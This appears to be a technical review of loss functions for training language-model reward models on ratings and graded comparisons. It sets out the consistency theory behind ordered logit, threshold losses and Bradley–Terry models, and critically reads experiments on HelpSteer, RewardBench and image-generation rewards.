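Raising a rating from y to y + 1 increases its upward pull by F_{y+1} − F_{y−1}, the modelled share of raters who give y or y + 1. Ordered logit thus gives more weight to steps between ratings that are common under the model at that score. At a score of 0.5 in the example, the step from 1 to 2 counts for 0.62 and the step from 2 to 3 for 0.82. Response F has many 3s, and they outweigh its 1s by more than they do in the mean.

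On a five-point scale, ordered logit can favour a response whose mean rating is substantially lower. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and compare a response that everyone rates 4 with one that 60% rate 5 and 40% rate 1. Their means are 4 and 3.4. The all-threshold logistic loss gives them scores of 2.12 and 0.83, but ordered logit gives them 2.00 and 2.32, so best-of-N would return the response that 40% of people rated 1. This happens because ordered logit's loss for a rating of 4 is lowest at 2, the middle of that rating's interval, so 4s alone can't raise the score above 2, while its loss for a 5 keeps falling as the score rises.

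It may seem odd that two logistic losses with the same best outputs under free thresholds should behave so differently here. A factorisation that Pedregosa and colleagues use to prove convexity helps to explain it. For a rating strictly between 1 and K, the ordered logit loss equals

log(1 + e^(θ_{y−1} − g)) + log(1 + e^(g − θ_y)) − log(1 − e^(θ_{y−1} − θ_y)).

The first two terms are the immediate-threshold logistic loss. The last depends only on the thresholds and keeps them apart. For ratings of 1 and K, the two losses are identical. So with the same thresholds, ordered logit and the immediate-threshold loss give every response the same score. The immediate-threshold loss targets zero-one error, for which the mean rating is irrelevant.

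The direction of the bias is predictable in the simplest case, a three-point scale with thresholds equally far from zero. If two responses have the same mean rating above 2, but one received only 1s and 3s and the other only 2s and 3s, ordered logit always gives the first a higher score than the second, and the exponential loss always gives it a lower one.

Ordered logit can still be a good model of ratings. It ranks responses in the same order as their mean ratings if the proportional odds assumption holds. If the assumption fails, its ranking of the better responses can depend substantially on how much people disagree about them.

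### Where the losses agree

One response stochastically dominates another if, at every threshold, at least as large a share of its raters score it above the threshold. G dominates F because it has fewer 1s and more 3s. E has no 1s but also fewer 3s than F or G, so it neither dominates nor is dominated by either.

When one response dominates another, all the losses in the table agree on the order, apart from ties. Dominance means that moving raters up the scale can turn the worse distribution into the better one. Under an all-threshold loss, moving a rater up across threshold k replaces φ(θ_k − g) with φ(g − θ_k). The difference φ(g − θ_k) − φ(θ_k − g) never increases with g, by the same condition that keeps free thresholds in order, so the move never favours lower scores. Under ordered logit, the upward pull of a rating, F_y + F_{y−1} − 1, rises with y, so moving a rater up always raises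 the score.

The choice of loss therefore matters only for candidates whose cumulative shares cross, meaning that one candidate has more raters than the other above one threshold but fewer above a different threshold. This happens with A and B, but probably not with a right and a wrong answer to the same factual question.

### Simulations with 15 distributions

Yamasaki and Tanaka measured how much shared thresholds alone degrade predictions. They simulated 100 items rated on a ten-point scale. They specified each item's rating distribution exactly, which removed sampling error, and let each item take any score, which removed the limits of a network. For each of seven binary losses, they tried an all-threshold version and two immediate-threshold versions, one of which forced the thresholds to stay in order. After training, they refitted the cut-offs to give the best labels for each target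 error.

The 15 distributions fall into five groups, each with three levels of spread. In three of the groups, an item's ratings have a single peak, or nearly so, and their spread depends almost entirely on the score. All the smooth losses reached the lowest possible error on these three groups, for all three targets.

In the fourth group, half of the items have widely spread ratings and half have narrowly spread ones, so proportional odds fails. Because the cut-offs are refitted, the squared error directly tests the order of the scores. It can be optimal only if sorting by score is compatible with the rounded mean ratings. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the labels.

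| Loss | Wide and medium spread | Wide and narrow spread | Medium and narrow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 1.250 | 1.135 | 0.800 |
| All-threshold logistic | 1.250 | 1.135 | 0.800 |
| All-threshold squared | 1.250 | 1.135 | 0.800 |
| All-threshold exponential | 1.250 | 1.136 | 0.801 |
| Immediate-threshold logistic | 1.250 | 1.136 | 0.800 |
| All-threshold hinge | 1.261 | 1.137 | 0.800 |

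The logistic and squared losses reach the optimum every time, as the identity implies, and the others come very close. The difference between the smooth losses looks negligible as long as each item's ratings have one peak. However, the test is coarse, because it doesn't penalize swapping two items within the same label, even though such a swap could make best-of-N return the wrong one.

For the last group, Yamasaki and Tanaka shuffled the ratings so that most distributions have several peaks. The order that suits the mean then does not suit the most common rating or the median, so errors on those two targets are considerably higher than necessary. At the narrowest spread, the all-threshold logistic loss labels 52% of ratings wrongly, although 35% is achievable, and its mean absolute error is 0.73 instead of 0.67. At the widest spread, the immediate-threshold logistic loss also has a squared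 error above the optimum, at 2.396 instead of 2.372.

The hinge loss and the absolute loss |1 − t|, which are both piecewise linear, gave many items the same score. With the absolute loss, these ties sometimes increased the error greatly. On one of the easy single-peaked distributions, its all-threshold version had a mean absolute error of 0.78 when 0.36 was possible.

Yamasaki and Tanaka then trained small neural networks on 900 examples drawn from similar distributions and compared them with multinomial logistic regression, which ignores the order of the labels and can represent any distribution. On single-peaked data, the smooth threshold losses did as well as the regression or better, even with mixed spreads, where the best shared-threshold model is slightly worse than the best unrestricted one. With so few examples, having less to estimate apparently helped more than flexibility did.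 On the shuffled distributions, most of the threshold methods did worse than the regression.

They found a similar pattern when they trained larger networks to estimate age from photographs in three collections of 55,000 to 164,000 faces each. The smooth all-threshold losses performed about as well as the regression, and the scores from the piecewise linear losses again bunched at a few values. Each person has only one age, so we can learn little from these results about responses on which raters disagree.

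### What changes when a network computes the score

So far, the score could take any value at any response. A neural network computes all its scores from the same weights, so it can't set each one independently, and this restriction needs its own theory. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that ordinary consistency is not relevant to a restricted set of models, because it concerns the best of all possible functions. The alternative is H-consistency, where H is the set of models under consideration, which is the same idea as Pedregosa and colleagues' consistency within a family. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which H-consistent losses that lacked ordinary consistency performed significantly better than a loss that had it.

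H-consistency still concerns only the limit of perfect training. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, work with inequalities that also cover imperfect models:

target excess + target gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess + surrogate gap).

Both excesses are relative to the best model in H, and Γ is a concave function that depends on the loss. The minimizability gap is the lowest expected loss that a single model in H can achieve, minus the average of the lowest losses achievable if a different model in H could be chosen for each response. The gap is zero when H is unrestricted and usually positive otherwise, and training does not reduce it.

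Shared thresholds create such a gap even when the score is free. Suppose half of all responses get ratings of 1, 2 and 3 from 10%, 80% and 10% of raters, and the other half from 45%, 10% and 45%. All have a mean of 2, so the best shared-threshold logistic model gives them all the same score, say 0, with thresholds at about −0.97 and 0.97. It predicts that 27.5% of raters give each response a 1, which is wrong for both kinds, and its expected loss is 0.163 above that of the best free-threshold model. For a gap of this size, the free-threshold bound allows an error of 0.4 points in the mean, but the model predicts every mean exactly. The bound derived above for shared thresholds correctly gives an error of zero.

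Mao and colleagues also analyse ranking directly, but only for two grades. Their pairwise loss compares two labelled responses drawn at random. If one has a thumbs-up and the other a thumbs-down, the loss is φ(difference in scores), where a positive difference favours the thumbs-up. If both have the same label, the loss is zero. They prove that a model trained with the ordinary logistic loss on single responses also does well on this pairwise loss. If the gaps are negligible, the excess pairwise loss is at most the excess single-response loss multiplied by twice the accuracy of the best possible classifier. For example, if that accuracy is 80% and the excess single-response loss is 0.02, the excess pairwise loss is at most 0.032. They prove a similar bound for the exponential loss and show that no useful bound of this form exists for the hinge loss.

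The result for the exponential loss does not extend to scales with more than two grades, as E and G show. With two grades, there is only one threshold, and the share of thumbs-up ratings determines both the mean and the whole distribution. With three or more grades, two responses can have the same mean but different distributions, and the exponential loss is sensitive to that difference.

For the logistic loss, part of the argument holds for any network, regardless of what it can represent. With the thresholds fixed, a response's ratings affect the training loss for the network's weights only through their mean. Fitting the thresholds additionally requires only the overall share of each rating in the dataset. A developer with several ratings per response could therefore store each response's average and the overall counts, discard the rest, and train exactly the same model.

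A second property concerns the last layer, which usually computes the score as a weighted sum of features. At the minimum of the training loss, without regularisation, the slope with respect to each weight is zero, which means that

the sum over training examples of (predicted mean − rating) × feature = 0.

This is the ratings counterpart of Patrini and colleagues' result on linear models. If a feature is 1 for responses that contain code and 0 for all others, the average predicted rating of the training responses with code equals their average actual rating, so the model can't systematically overrate them.

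The reward model can still rank two responses with code in the wrong order. If the features allow the score only to rise or only to fall with length, and people prefer medium-length answers, then no loss will put the best answer first. Even a network that could represent the correct order may not learn it, because the weights that predict the ratings best overall may not sort the responses correctly, as Qian and Murphy's treatment example illustrates. The identity guarantees the right order if the score is free to fit each response separately. For a network, the guarantee is limited by the error bound on the predicted means.

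## Graded comparisons of two responses: proofs and training results

The grade in a graded comparison, such as "slightly better", is also an ordered label, so a developer can train on it with the same threshold losses used for ratings. But the guarantees change, because the grade describes a pair of responses and the reward model must score each response separately.

### Predicting which of two responses wins

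Without grades, comparing two responses is the thumbs-up problem with pairs as inputs. Let η(y, y′) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response y′ for the same prompt. A model predicts that y wins if its output for the pair is positive. Under the logistic loss, the best output is again the log-odds of η, which is positive exactly when most annotators prefer y.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, state this as a Fisher consistency theorem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its score for a response is a constant times the log of the factor by which training has changed the response's probability. Wills and colleagues also show that the model's accuracy is below the best achievable by at most √(2 × excess loss), so an excess loss of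 0.02 means a gap of at most 20 percentage points. They present both results as standard facts about the logistic loss. In DPO, a correct sign means only that the preferred response has become more likely relative to the other one, and both can have become less likely.

Predicting the winner is also a different goal from finding the higher mean rating. Suppose the 55% of raters who give response B a 5 all give response A a 4, and the other 45% give B a 1. Then 55% prefer B, although A's mean rating is 4.4 and B's is 3.2. An ungraded comparison counts a slight preference as much as a strong one.

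### Scores have to add up

A reward model's output for a pair of responses is a difference of scores, r(y) − r(y′), so the outputs for different pairs cannot all be set independently. For any three responses, the differences from the first to the second, the second to the third and the third back to the first must add up to zero. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response to the second and 70% prefer the second to the third, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 84% prefer the first to the third. If only 70% do, no scores can fit all three comparisons exactly, even though the preferences have a clear order.

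Wills and colleagues sum the true log-odds around such a triangle, square the sum and average the squares over random triples of responses. The result, the triangle-curl, is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. They prove that the best possible scores have an excess logistic loss of at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl. If three equally common responses have the preferences just described, this bound is about 0.007. They also prove a lower bound on the excess loss when all true and predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, so a larger network cannot remove it.

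What order do the scores take when the model doesn't fit? Suppose annotators compare every candidate equally often with every other. At the minimum of the logistic loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero, which gives

the sum over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = the sum over y′ of η(y, y′).

Adding ½ to both sides for the comparison of y with itself makes the left side the same increasing function of r(y) for every candidate. The scores therefore rank responses by average win rate, much as the all-threshold logistic loss ranks them by mean rating. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) cites a related analysis which found that DPO acts like a Borda count, the voting rule that ranks candidates by their average position on the ballots.

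The response with the highest average win rate can differ from the one the majority prefers. Suppose 55% of annotators rank response P above both Q and S, the other 45% rank it below both, and 90% prefer Q to S. A majority prefers P to each of the others, but P's average win rate is 55%, while Q's is 67.5% (the mean of 45% against P and 90% against S).

| | Share preferring it to P | Share preferring it to Q | Share preferring it to S | Average win rate |
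|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Q | 45% | – | 90% | 67.5% |
| S | 45% | 10% | – | 27.5% |

A majority prefers P to each of the others, but the Bradley–Terry scores rank Q first. The order P, Q, S would predict 66.7% of individual judgements correctly, compared with 63.3% for the learned order. So when the output must be a difference of scores, the logistic loss is no longer Fisher consistent for predicting winners, even if some set of scores would predict every majority correctly. Ranking Q first may not be bad for choosing a response, though, since 45% of annotators think P is the worst of the three.

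Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013), in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*, prove a much broader negative result. Convex losses that are consistent for binary classification are not consistent for ranking several items from pairwise preferences, even in favourable cases with little noise. To fix this, they combine many people's partial preferences about the same query before fitting a model. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Losses* (2012) shows that non-linear convex losses on score differences are also inconsistent for ordering the labels that might apply to an item, while some losses on one label at a time are consistent. This is because a loss on single labels makes each score an increasing function of that label's own probability, while a pairwise loss distorts the differences between scores.

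This obstacle is easy to miss in practice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their work on Bradley–Terry models, that annotators typically compare each response with only one other. Such data contain no triangles, so scores could fit every training pair perfectly. The conflict appears only when the model must rank 16 candidates for one prompt.

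### Order consistency without Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues ask whether the Bradley–Terry model is necessary for order consistency, the requirement that a reward model rank responses in the same order as the true reward. Their alternative trains a binary classifier on individual responses rather than pairs, with every winner labeled "yes" and every loser "no", and uses the classifier's output as the score.

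With the logistic loss and freely chosen scores, the classifier's best output for a response is the log-odds of that response's average win rate. If every candidate faces the others equally often, the classifier therefore ranks the candidates exactly as Bradley–Terry does, and it also puts Q above P. The two methods can differ when some responses face stronger opponents than others, because only Bradley–Terry accounts for the opponent's score.

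Sun and colleagues compared the approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six base language models, two datasets and several levels of annotation noise. They conclude that the classifier is an effective and more flexible alternative. Their theorem on order consistency gives weaker support. It assumes that annotators are more likely to be right when the true rewards are further apart, and it bounds the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Even if a model's rankings match the annotators' on 99.5% of pairs, and the annotators are right at least 98% of the time on every pair, which is true of few collections of human preferences, the theorem guarantees only that the model ranks roughly 70% of pairs correctly.

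### Pairs that a model can barely separate

A network is also limited in the scores it can produce. Mohri and Zhong consider classes of models with a property they call equicontinuity. In such a class, for any gap, however small, there is a pair of responses whose scores differ by no more than that gap under every model. Two long answers that differ in one digit might be such a pair.

Suppose the data consist of one such pair, everyone prefers the same response, and no model in the class can separate the two scores by more than 0.01. A model that gives both responses a score of zero has a logistic loss of 0.693, while the best model in the class has a loss of at least 0.688. The first model's excess loss is therefore at most 0.005, yet it fails to rank the only pair. Mohri and Zhong prove that for such classes, any bound on the ranking error that depends only on the excess loss and holds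 for every distribution must allow an error of 100%.

This doesn't contradict the bound of Wills and colleagues, who measure the excess loss against the best of all functions. In the example, that function has a loss of zero, so the excess is 0.693. Mohri and Zhong write that a model can reduce the surrogate loss to zero and still rank badly. Their proof concerns the excess loss, and this claim is false for the logistic loss itself, because every misranked or tied pair has a loss of at least log 2. A model with an average loss of 0.07 therefore gets at most about 10% of its training or test judgements wrong.

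Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to add a margin to the loss, which becomes φ(d − γ), where d is the winner's score minus the loser's and γ is a positive number. A small lead then still incurs a sizeable loss. They derive a bound on the ranking error for this loss, with an extra term for the difficulty of meeting the margin. This term stays large when annotators disagree. If they split 70–30 on every pair, convexity implies that the term is at least 30 percentage points for any convex loss and any margin. The bound is therefore informative mainly when annotators are close to unanimous.

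A fixed margin also forces apart the scores of responses that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong make the margin grow with the difference in meaning between the two responses, and report that the resulting language model won 58.5% of head-to-head comparisons of generated text. Developers had already set margins more directly, using annotators' grades.

### How many slight preferences equal a strong one?

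Afsharrad and colleagues describe three common ways of adding grades to the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(d).

- Margin Bradley–Terry, which the developers of Llama 2 used, replaces d with d − m, where m runs from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better".
- Scaled Bradley–Terry multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the grade.
- The soft-label loss treats a grade as a probability that the winner is better, for example 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "significantly better". It charges −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d).

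They object that developers choose these numbers by intuition. The numbers matter a great deal when annotators disagree. Suppose annotators grade A against B, and 55% find B slightly better while 45% find A significantly better. The last two rows of the table use a seven-level scale from −3 to 3, with thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. On this scale, "slightly better" is 1 and "significantly better" is 3.

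| Loss | Slight preferences that balance one significant preference | Best score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | −0.20 |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 1.3 | 0.21 |
| Soft label | 1.8 | 0.26 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 3 | 0.90 |
| Ordered logit | 2.1 | 0.79 |
| All-threshold logistic | 3 | 0.89 |

Every loss that uses the grades ranks A first, as the mean ratings do, while plain Bradley–Terry ranks B first. The ratio of annotators who slightly prefer B to those who strongly prefer A is 1.22, so a loss favours A if its figure in the middle column is above 1.22. The margin loss's figure is only just above that.

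For the all-threshold logistic loss, the figure of 3 comes from the numbering of the grades and is the same for any thresholds. If annotators compare all candidates equally often and in random order, the slope argument used for Bradley–Terry shows that this loss ranks candidates by their average grade against the others. For ordered logit, the figure depends on the thresholds. Moving them four times further from zero reduces it to 1.14, and ordered logit then puts B first.

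### Grades as estimates of what others prefer

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, who are not the authors of the survey cited earlier, give the grades a different meaning. They code each grade as a number Z between 0 and 1 and assume that, for every pair,

average of Z over annotators = η(y, y′).

They call this "marginal unbiasedness" and motivate it with Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was off by one pound. On this view, annotators who choose "slightly better" are estimating that 75% of people would prefer the response. They suggest that annotation guidelines define the label this way.

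The assumption fails if annotators report the strength of their own preference. In the example with A and B, a typical coding would be 0.25 for "A is slightly worse" and 1 for "A is significantly better". The average is then 0.59, so the loss would rank A first, although only 45% of annotators prefer it. The developer may want that ranking, but the theory's reason for it would not apply.

Their training loss is the soft-label loss with Z in place of p. This loss is linear in Z, so its expected value for a pair depends only on the average of Z. Any two grading scales that satisfy the assumption therefore give every reward model the same expected loss. With unlimited data, using five grades instead of two leads to the same scores and does not remove any conflict between preferences and the Bradley–Terry model.

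Grades help by reducing noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer y. With two labels, Z must be 1 for 80% of annotators and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also declare a tie, coded as 0.5, then 60% could answer 1 and 40% could answer 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.06. With labels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the variance can be as low as 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that an unbiased distribution of labels exists whenever the scale covers η, and that every such distribution is a mixture of distributions on two labels.

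They turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the difference between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on new data. The proof relates a fine scale to a coarse one by rounding each fine label at random in a way that preserves its average. A tie, for example, becomes a win or a loss with equal probability. Since the loss is linear in the label, the loss on a fine label is the average of the losses on its rounded versions. The complexity involves a maximum over all models, and the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima, so the complexity with finer labels is no higher than with coarser ones. The theorem applies when one scale is a rounded version of the other in this sense, and it doesn't give the size of the improvement. It also covers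 DPO and a version of the hinge loss.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory with labels simulated from an existing reward model. They compared training on exact probabilities with training on five, three and two levels. Finer labels gave more accurate reward models, both on data like the training data and on different data. In a second experiment, they varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. Including some ties improved the result. A tie provides information because its loss is lowest when the two responses have equal scores.

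The simulated labels met the unbiasedness assumption by construction, so the experiments support the claim that less noisy labels help but cannot show whether human grades are unbiased. The result on ties is evidence against a common practice. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades, merged the top two and discarded all the other comparisons.

### Learning the thresholds from the data

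Afsharrad and colleagues apply ordinal regression to the grades and learn the thresholds during training. They use ordered logit and the all-threshold logistic loss, with the score difference r(y) − r(y′) in place of a single response's score. A scale from −3 to 3 has seven levels and needs six thresholds. The model learns the logarithms of the gaps between thresholds, which keeps the thresholds in order.

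The authors prove two theorems. The first concerns training data in which every score difference lies between the correct thresholds. Multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 then reduces the loss, and larger multipliers bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite solution is optimal. They therefore add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared thresholds, which indirectly limits the scores too.

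The theorem's condition cannot hold if two annotators give the same pair different grades, but a large network trained on one grade per pair can come close to meeting it. Without the penalty, the thresholds did keep growing during training. With a small penalty, they settled after several sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded checkpoints saved during these jumps because the scores were unstable. Mohri and Zhong use the same scaling to show that stretching the scores can satisfy any margin if the data are finite and free of contradictions.

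The second theorem shows that if swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the grade, the thresholds under ordered logit must be symmetric around zero, which leaves three to learn instead of six. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that asymmetric thresholds might capture psychological effects such as greater caution in praise than in criticism. That seems doubtful, because "the first is significantly better" and "the second is significantly worse" describe the same judgement. An asymmetry could only come from the order in which annotators see the responses.

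The paper doesn't prove Fisher consistency, either in the two theorems or elsewhere. The free-threshold proofs of Pedregosa and colleagues would apply to a model that could set its outputs separately for each pair, but a model whose output is a difference of scores cannot do this.

### Results on two datasets and three models

The researchers trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two datasets of human comparisons graded on a seven-level scale. They started from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and evaluated the trained reward models on RewardBench and a similar test set, RM-Bench. All the training labels were comparisons, so the experiments do not test reward models trained on single ratings. The table gives the average accuracy on RewardBench.

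| Method | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Mistral, HelpSteer2 | Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | Llama, HelpSteer3 | Mistral, HelpSteer3 | Zephyr, HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin Bradley–Terry | .802 | .749 | .768 | .771 | .727 | .707 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | .757 | .800 | .781 | .781 | .756 | .730 |
| Soft label | .722 | .694 | .807 | .805 | .699 | .700 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | .843 | .779 | .768 | .807 | .749 | .764 |
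| Ordered logit, asymmetric | .809 | .767 | .777 | .765 | .704 | .685 |
| All-threshold, asymmetric | .820 | .783 | .792 | .764 | .687 | .674 |

Symmetric ordered logit has the best score in three of the six columns and the best overall average, .785 against .768 for scaled Bradley–Terry. On RM-Bench it is best in four of six columns. But with Zephyr on HelpSteer2 it ties for last, and the soft-label loss has the best score. The all-threshold loss is second in every HelpSteer2 column and last in every HelpSteer3 column.

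The researchers tested the all-threshold loss only with asymmetric thresholds, so the fair comparison is with the asymmetric version of ordered logit. Their averages are almost the same, .753 and .751. Ordered logit's advantage seems to come from symmetric thresholds, and nobody has reported how the all-threshold loss performs with them, so these results don't show that ordered logit is the better loss.

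Each result also comes from a single training run. In the label-noise tests, the score fell to .808 when the researchers altered 75% of the labels but rose to .846 when they altered all of them. More noise should not help, so differences of three or four points between methods could easily be due to chance, and many of the differences in the table are smaller than that.

### Error sizes and predicted grades

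Afsharrad and colleagues also compared symmetric ordered logit with plain Bradley–Terry, using Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, ordered logit ranked 282 pairs wrongly, 35% fewer than Bradley–Terry's 433. In the pairs each model ranked wrongly, the two scores differed by an average of 0.50 for ordered logit and 3.83 for Bradley–Terry. The authors take the smaller difference as evidence that ordered logit's errors are less severe.

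The reduction in the number of errors is meaningful, but the reduction in their size is hard to interpret. Dividing every Bradley–Terry score by eight would make that model's errors about as small as the ordered logit model's without changing the order of any two responses. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit scores small, and the Bradley–Terry model has no comparable constraint. A better test would divide the size of the errors by the typical size of the correct differences.

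In another experiment, the researchers tested whether developers could train a reward model in one of the older ways and add thresholds afterwards. They froze three such models, fitted thresholds to the models' score differences, and predicted the grades of 448 held-out comparisons.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Exact grade | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Bradley–Terry, thresholds added later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
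| Margin Bradley–Terry, thresholds added later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric ordered logit, trained jointly | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Joint training was clearly better at predicting grades. It did better still on HelpSteer3, predicting about 55% of validation grades exactly and 85% within one level. However, the later fitting could only move the thresholds, not rescale the scores. Ordered logit assumes a fixed amount of noise relative to the scores, so a model with scores on a much larger scale is at a disadvantage. Fitting a common multiplier for the scores as well would show how much of the gap comes from scale. Adding thresholds never changes the order of the scores, so the experiment does not test which response best-of-N would return.

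### Noisy grades

The label-noise tests used only symmetric ordered logit, again with Llama and HelpSteer2. In one test, the researchers moved a share of the grades up or down by one level, with equal probability. In the other, they replaced a share with grades drawn at random from the whole scale. The table gives the RewardBench averages. With the original labels, the average was .843.

| Share of grades altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
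|---|---|---|
| 25% | .828 | .804 |
| 50% | .829 | .757 |
| 75% | .808 | .722 |
| 100% | .846 | .532 |

The model tolerates one-level errors well because moving a grade by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses a preference. Upward and downward moves also cancel out on average, except at the ends of the scale.

Replacing grades with random ones does more harm. The authors describe performance with 25% of grades replaced as matching the clean baseline. That is true on RM-Bench (.655 against .654), but the RewardBench score is almost four points lower. In theory, random grades average zero, so replacing a quarter of the original grades with them shrinks every pair's average grade by a quarter without changing the order of the averages. With unlimited data, a loss that depends only on the average grade would therefore still rank the responses correctly. HelpSteer2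 has only 8,677 training pairs, too few for the noise to average out completely.

The one-level moves are equally likely in both directions, so they have no consistent bias, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them "systematic" and say the learned thresholds absorb the bias. An annotator who always favours the longer response, for instance, would make a systematic error. Thresholds could not correct this error, because it depends on the responses themselves and the reward model would learn it as part of the score.

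## Training experiments on ratings of single responses

Most developers who train reward models on ratings of single responses use least squares, and few use a threshold loss. The ideal score under least squares is the mean rating, so least squares ranks responses in the same order as the all-threshold logistic loss. It also has a simpler error guarantee, because each response's excess loss equals the squared error in its predicted mean rating. An average excess loss of 0.04 therefore means a root-mean-square error of 0.2 points.

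Most of the published experiments therefore pit ratings against comparisons, and few pit one rating loss against another.

### Rating and comparing the same responses

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful of these experiments in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They added comparisons to HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Three to five annotators rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other attributes, then marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie.

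The researchers fine-tuned the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model with least squares on the ratings and with three Bradley–Terry losses on the comparisons. For the last two rows, they started from the first row's model and trained it further.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Least squares, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Least squares, five attributes | 92.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
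| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Least squares, then scaled Bradley–Terry on collected comparisons | 93.7 |
| Least squares, then scaled Bradley–Terry on comparisons derived from ratings | 92.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little, provided that the loss uses all the information in them. The 0.3-point gap between the best model of each kind is too small to show which kind is better. The sampling error of a 93% accuracy on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs is about half a point, and for each method the researchers reported whichever of four checkpoints scored highest on the benchmark. They also discarded about 30% of the pairs because annotators disagreed too widely or had no clear preference on average, but did not apply this filter to the ratings, so the data were not perfectly matched.

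They also report that, in early experiments, comparisons derived from rating differences trained weaker Bradley–Terry models. The published evidence is in the last two rows of the table, where training on the collected comparisons raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7 and training on the derived ones gave 92.9. This suggests that the collected comparisons contain information that the ratings lack. The result doesn't show how well derived comparisons work for training from scratch, because the starting model had already learned from the same ratings and the derived comparisons added no new information.

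The additional information probably comes from tied ratings. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Otherwise preferences and ratings agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in ratings. Some of that agreement may arise because annotators compared the responses just after rating them.

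Least squares on HelpSteer2 estimates the mean of the final ratings, not the mean over all raters, because each final rating is an average that leaves out outliers. For the comparisons, HelpSteer2 averaged the three most similar labels. Suppose the same rule applies to five ratings of a response that 75% of raters would give a 5 and 25% a 1. Its true mean is 4, but the three most similar ratings are all 5s about 90% of the time, so its average label is 4.6. A response that 70% rate 4 and 30% rate 5 has a higher true mean, 4.3, but a lower average label, about 4.2. A model that fits these labels perfectly would rank the divisive response higher.

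RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, according to labels from other sources. It doesn't test whether the model can find the response with the highest mean rating among many candidates. It also doesn't measure a practical advantage of least squares, which is that its scores stay close to the rating scale, so a developer can reject every candidate below a fixed score. The scores of the best Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

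### Smaller models and video

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained both kinds of model on the same two sets of labels, starting from 40 smaller language models. For both kinds, a few base models beat a Llama model of similar size, by up to 14%. That margin is much larger than the gap between least squares and scaled Bradley–Terry in the table above, so a result from one base model may not carry over to another. The least-squares models predicted five attributes, which the researchers combined into one score using weights chosen to rank as many validation pairs correctly as possible. Because the weights were fitted to comparisons, these models don't test training on ratings alone.

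For videos, training on comparisons worked better than training on ratings. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had professional annotators compare pairs of generated videos and also rate each video from 1 to 5. They trained a two-billion-parameter model on growing subsets of the data, once on the ratings with least squares and once on the comparisons with Bradley–Terry. The Bradley–Terry model predicted held-out preferences more accurately at every subset size. The researchers attribute this to annotators' ability to tell apart two videos with the same rating, which fits the 45.5% figure for text. *SoliReward* (2025), also on video, adds that forcing a borderline sample into one of several levels makes its label noisy.

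But the held-out labels were themselves comparisons, so the test favoured the model trained on comparisons. Even a model that predicted every mean rating exactly would be marked wrong whenever the majority preferred the response with the lower mean, as can happen with A and B. The experiment shows that training on comparisons works better for predicting comparisons, but it doesn't show which model would find the best-rated response if that means the one with the highest mean rating.

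### Rewards for an image generator

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, compared two reward models by training an image generator with each. The first reward model assigned a probability to each rating from 1 to 5 and used the expected rating as its score. Its training minimised the squared difference between this score and an annotator's rating. The second learned from pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The generator trained with the first made images with finer texture and fewer artefacts than the generator trained with the second, and the developers adopted ratings for all their reward models of this type.

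The squared loss depends only on the mean rating implied by the five probabilities. A model that puts all its probability on 3 has the same loss as one that splits it equally between 1 and 5. The probabilities therefore need not match the distribution of human ratings, so the developers couldn't use them to rank images by the share of their ratings that were 5s.

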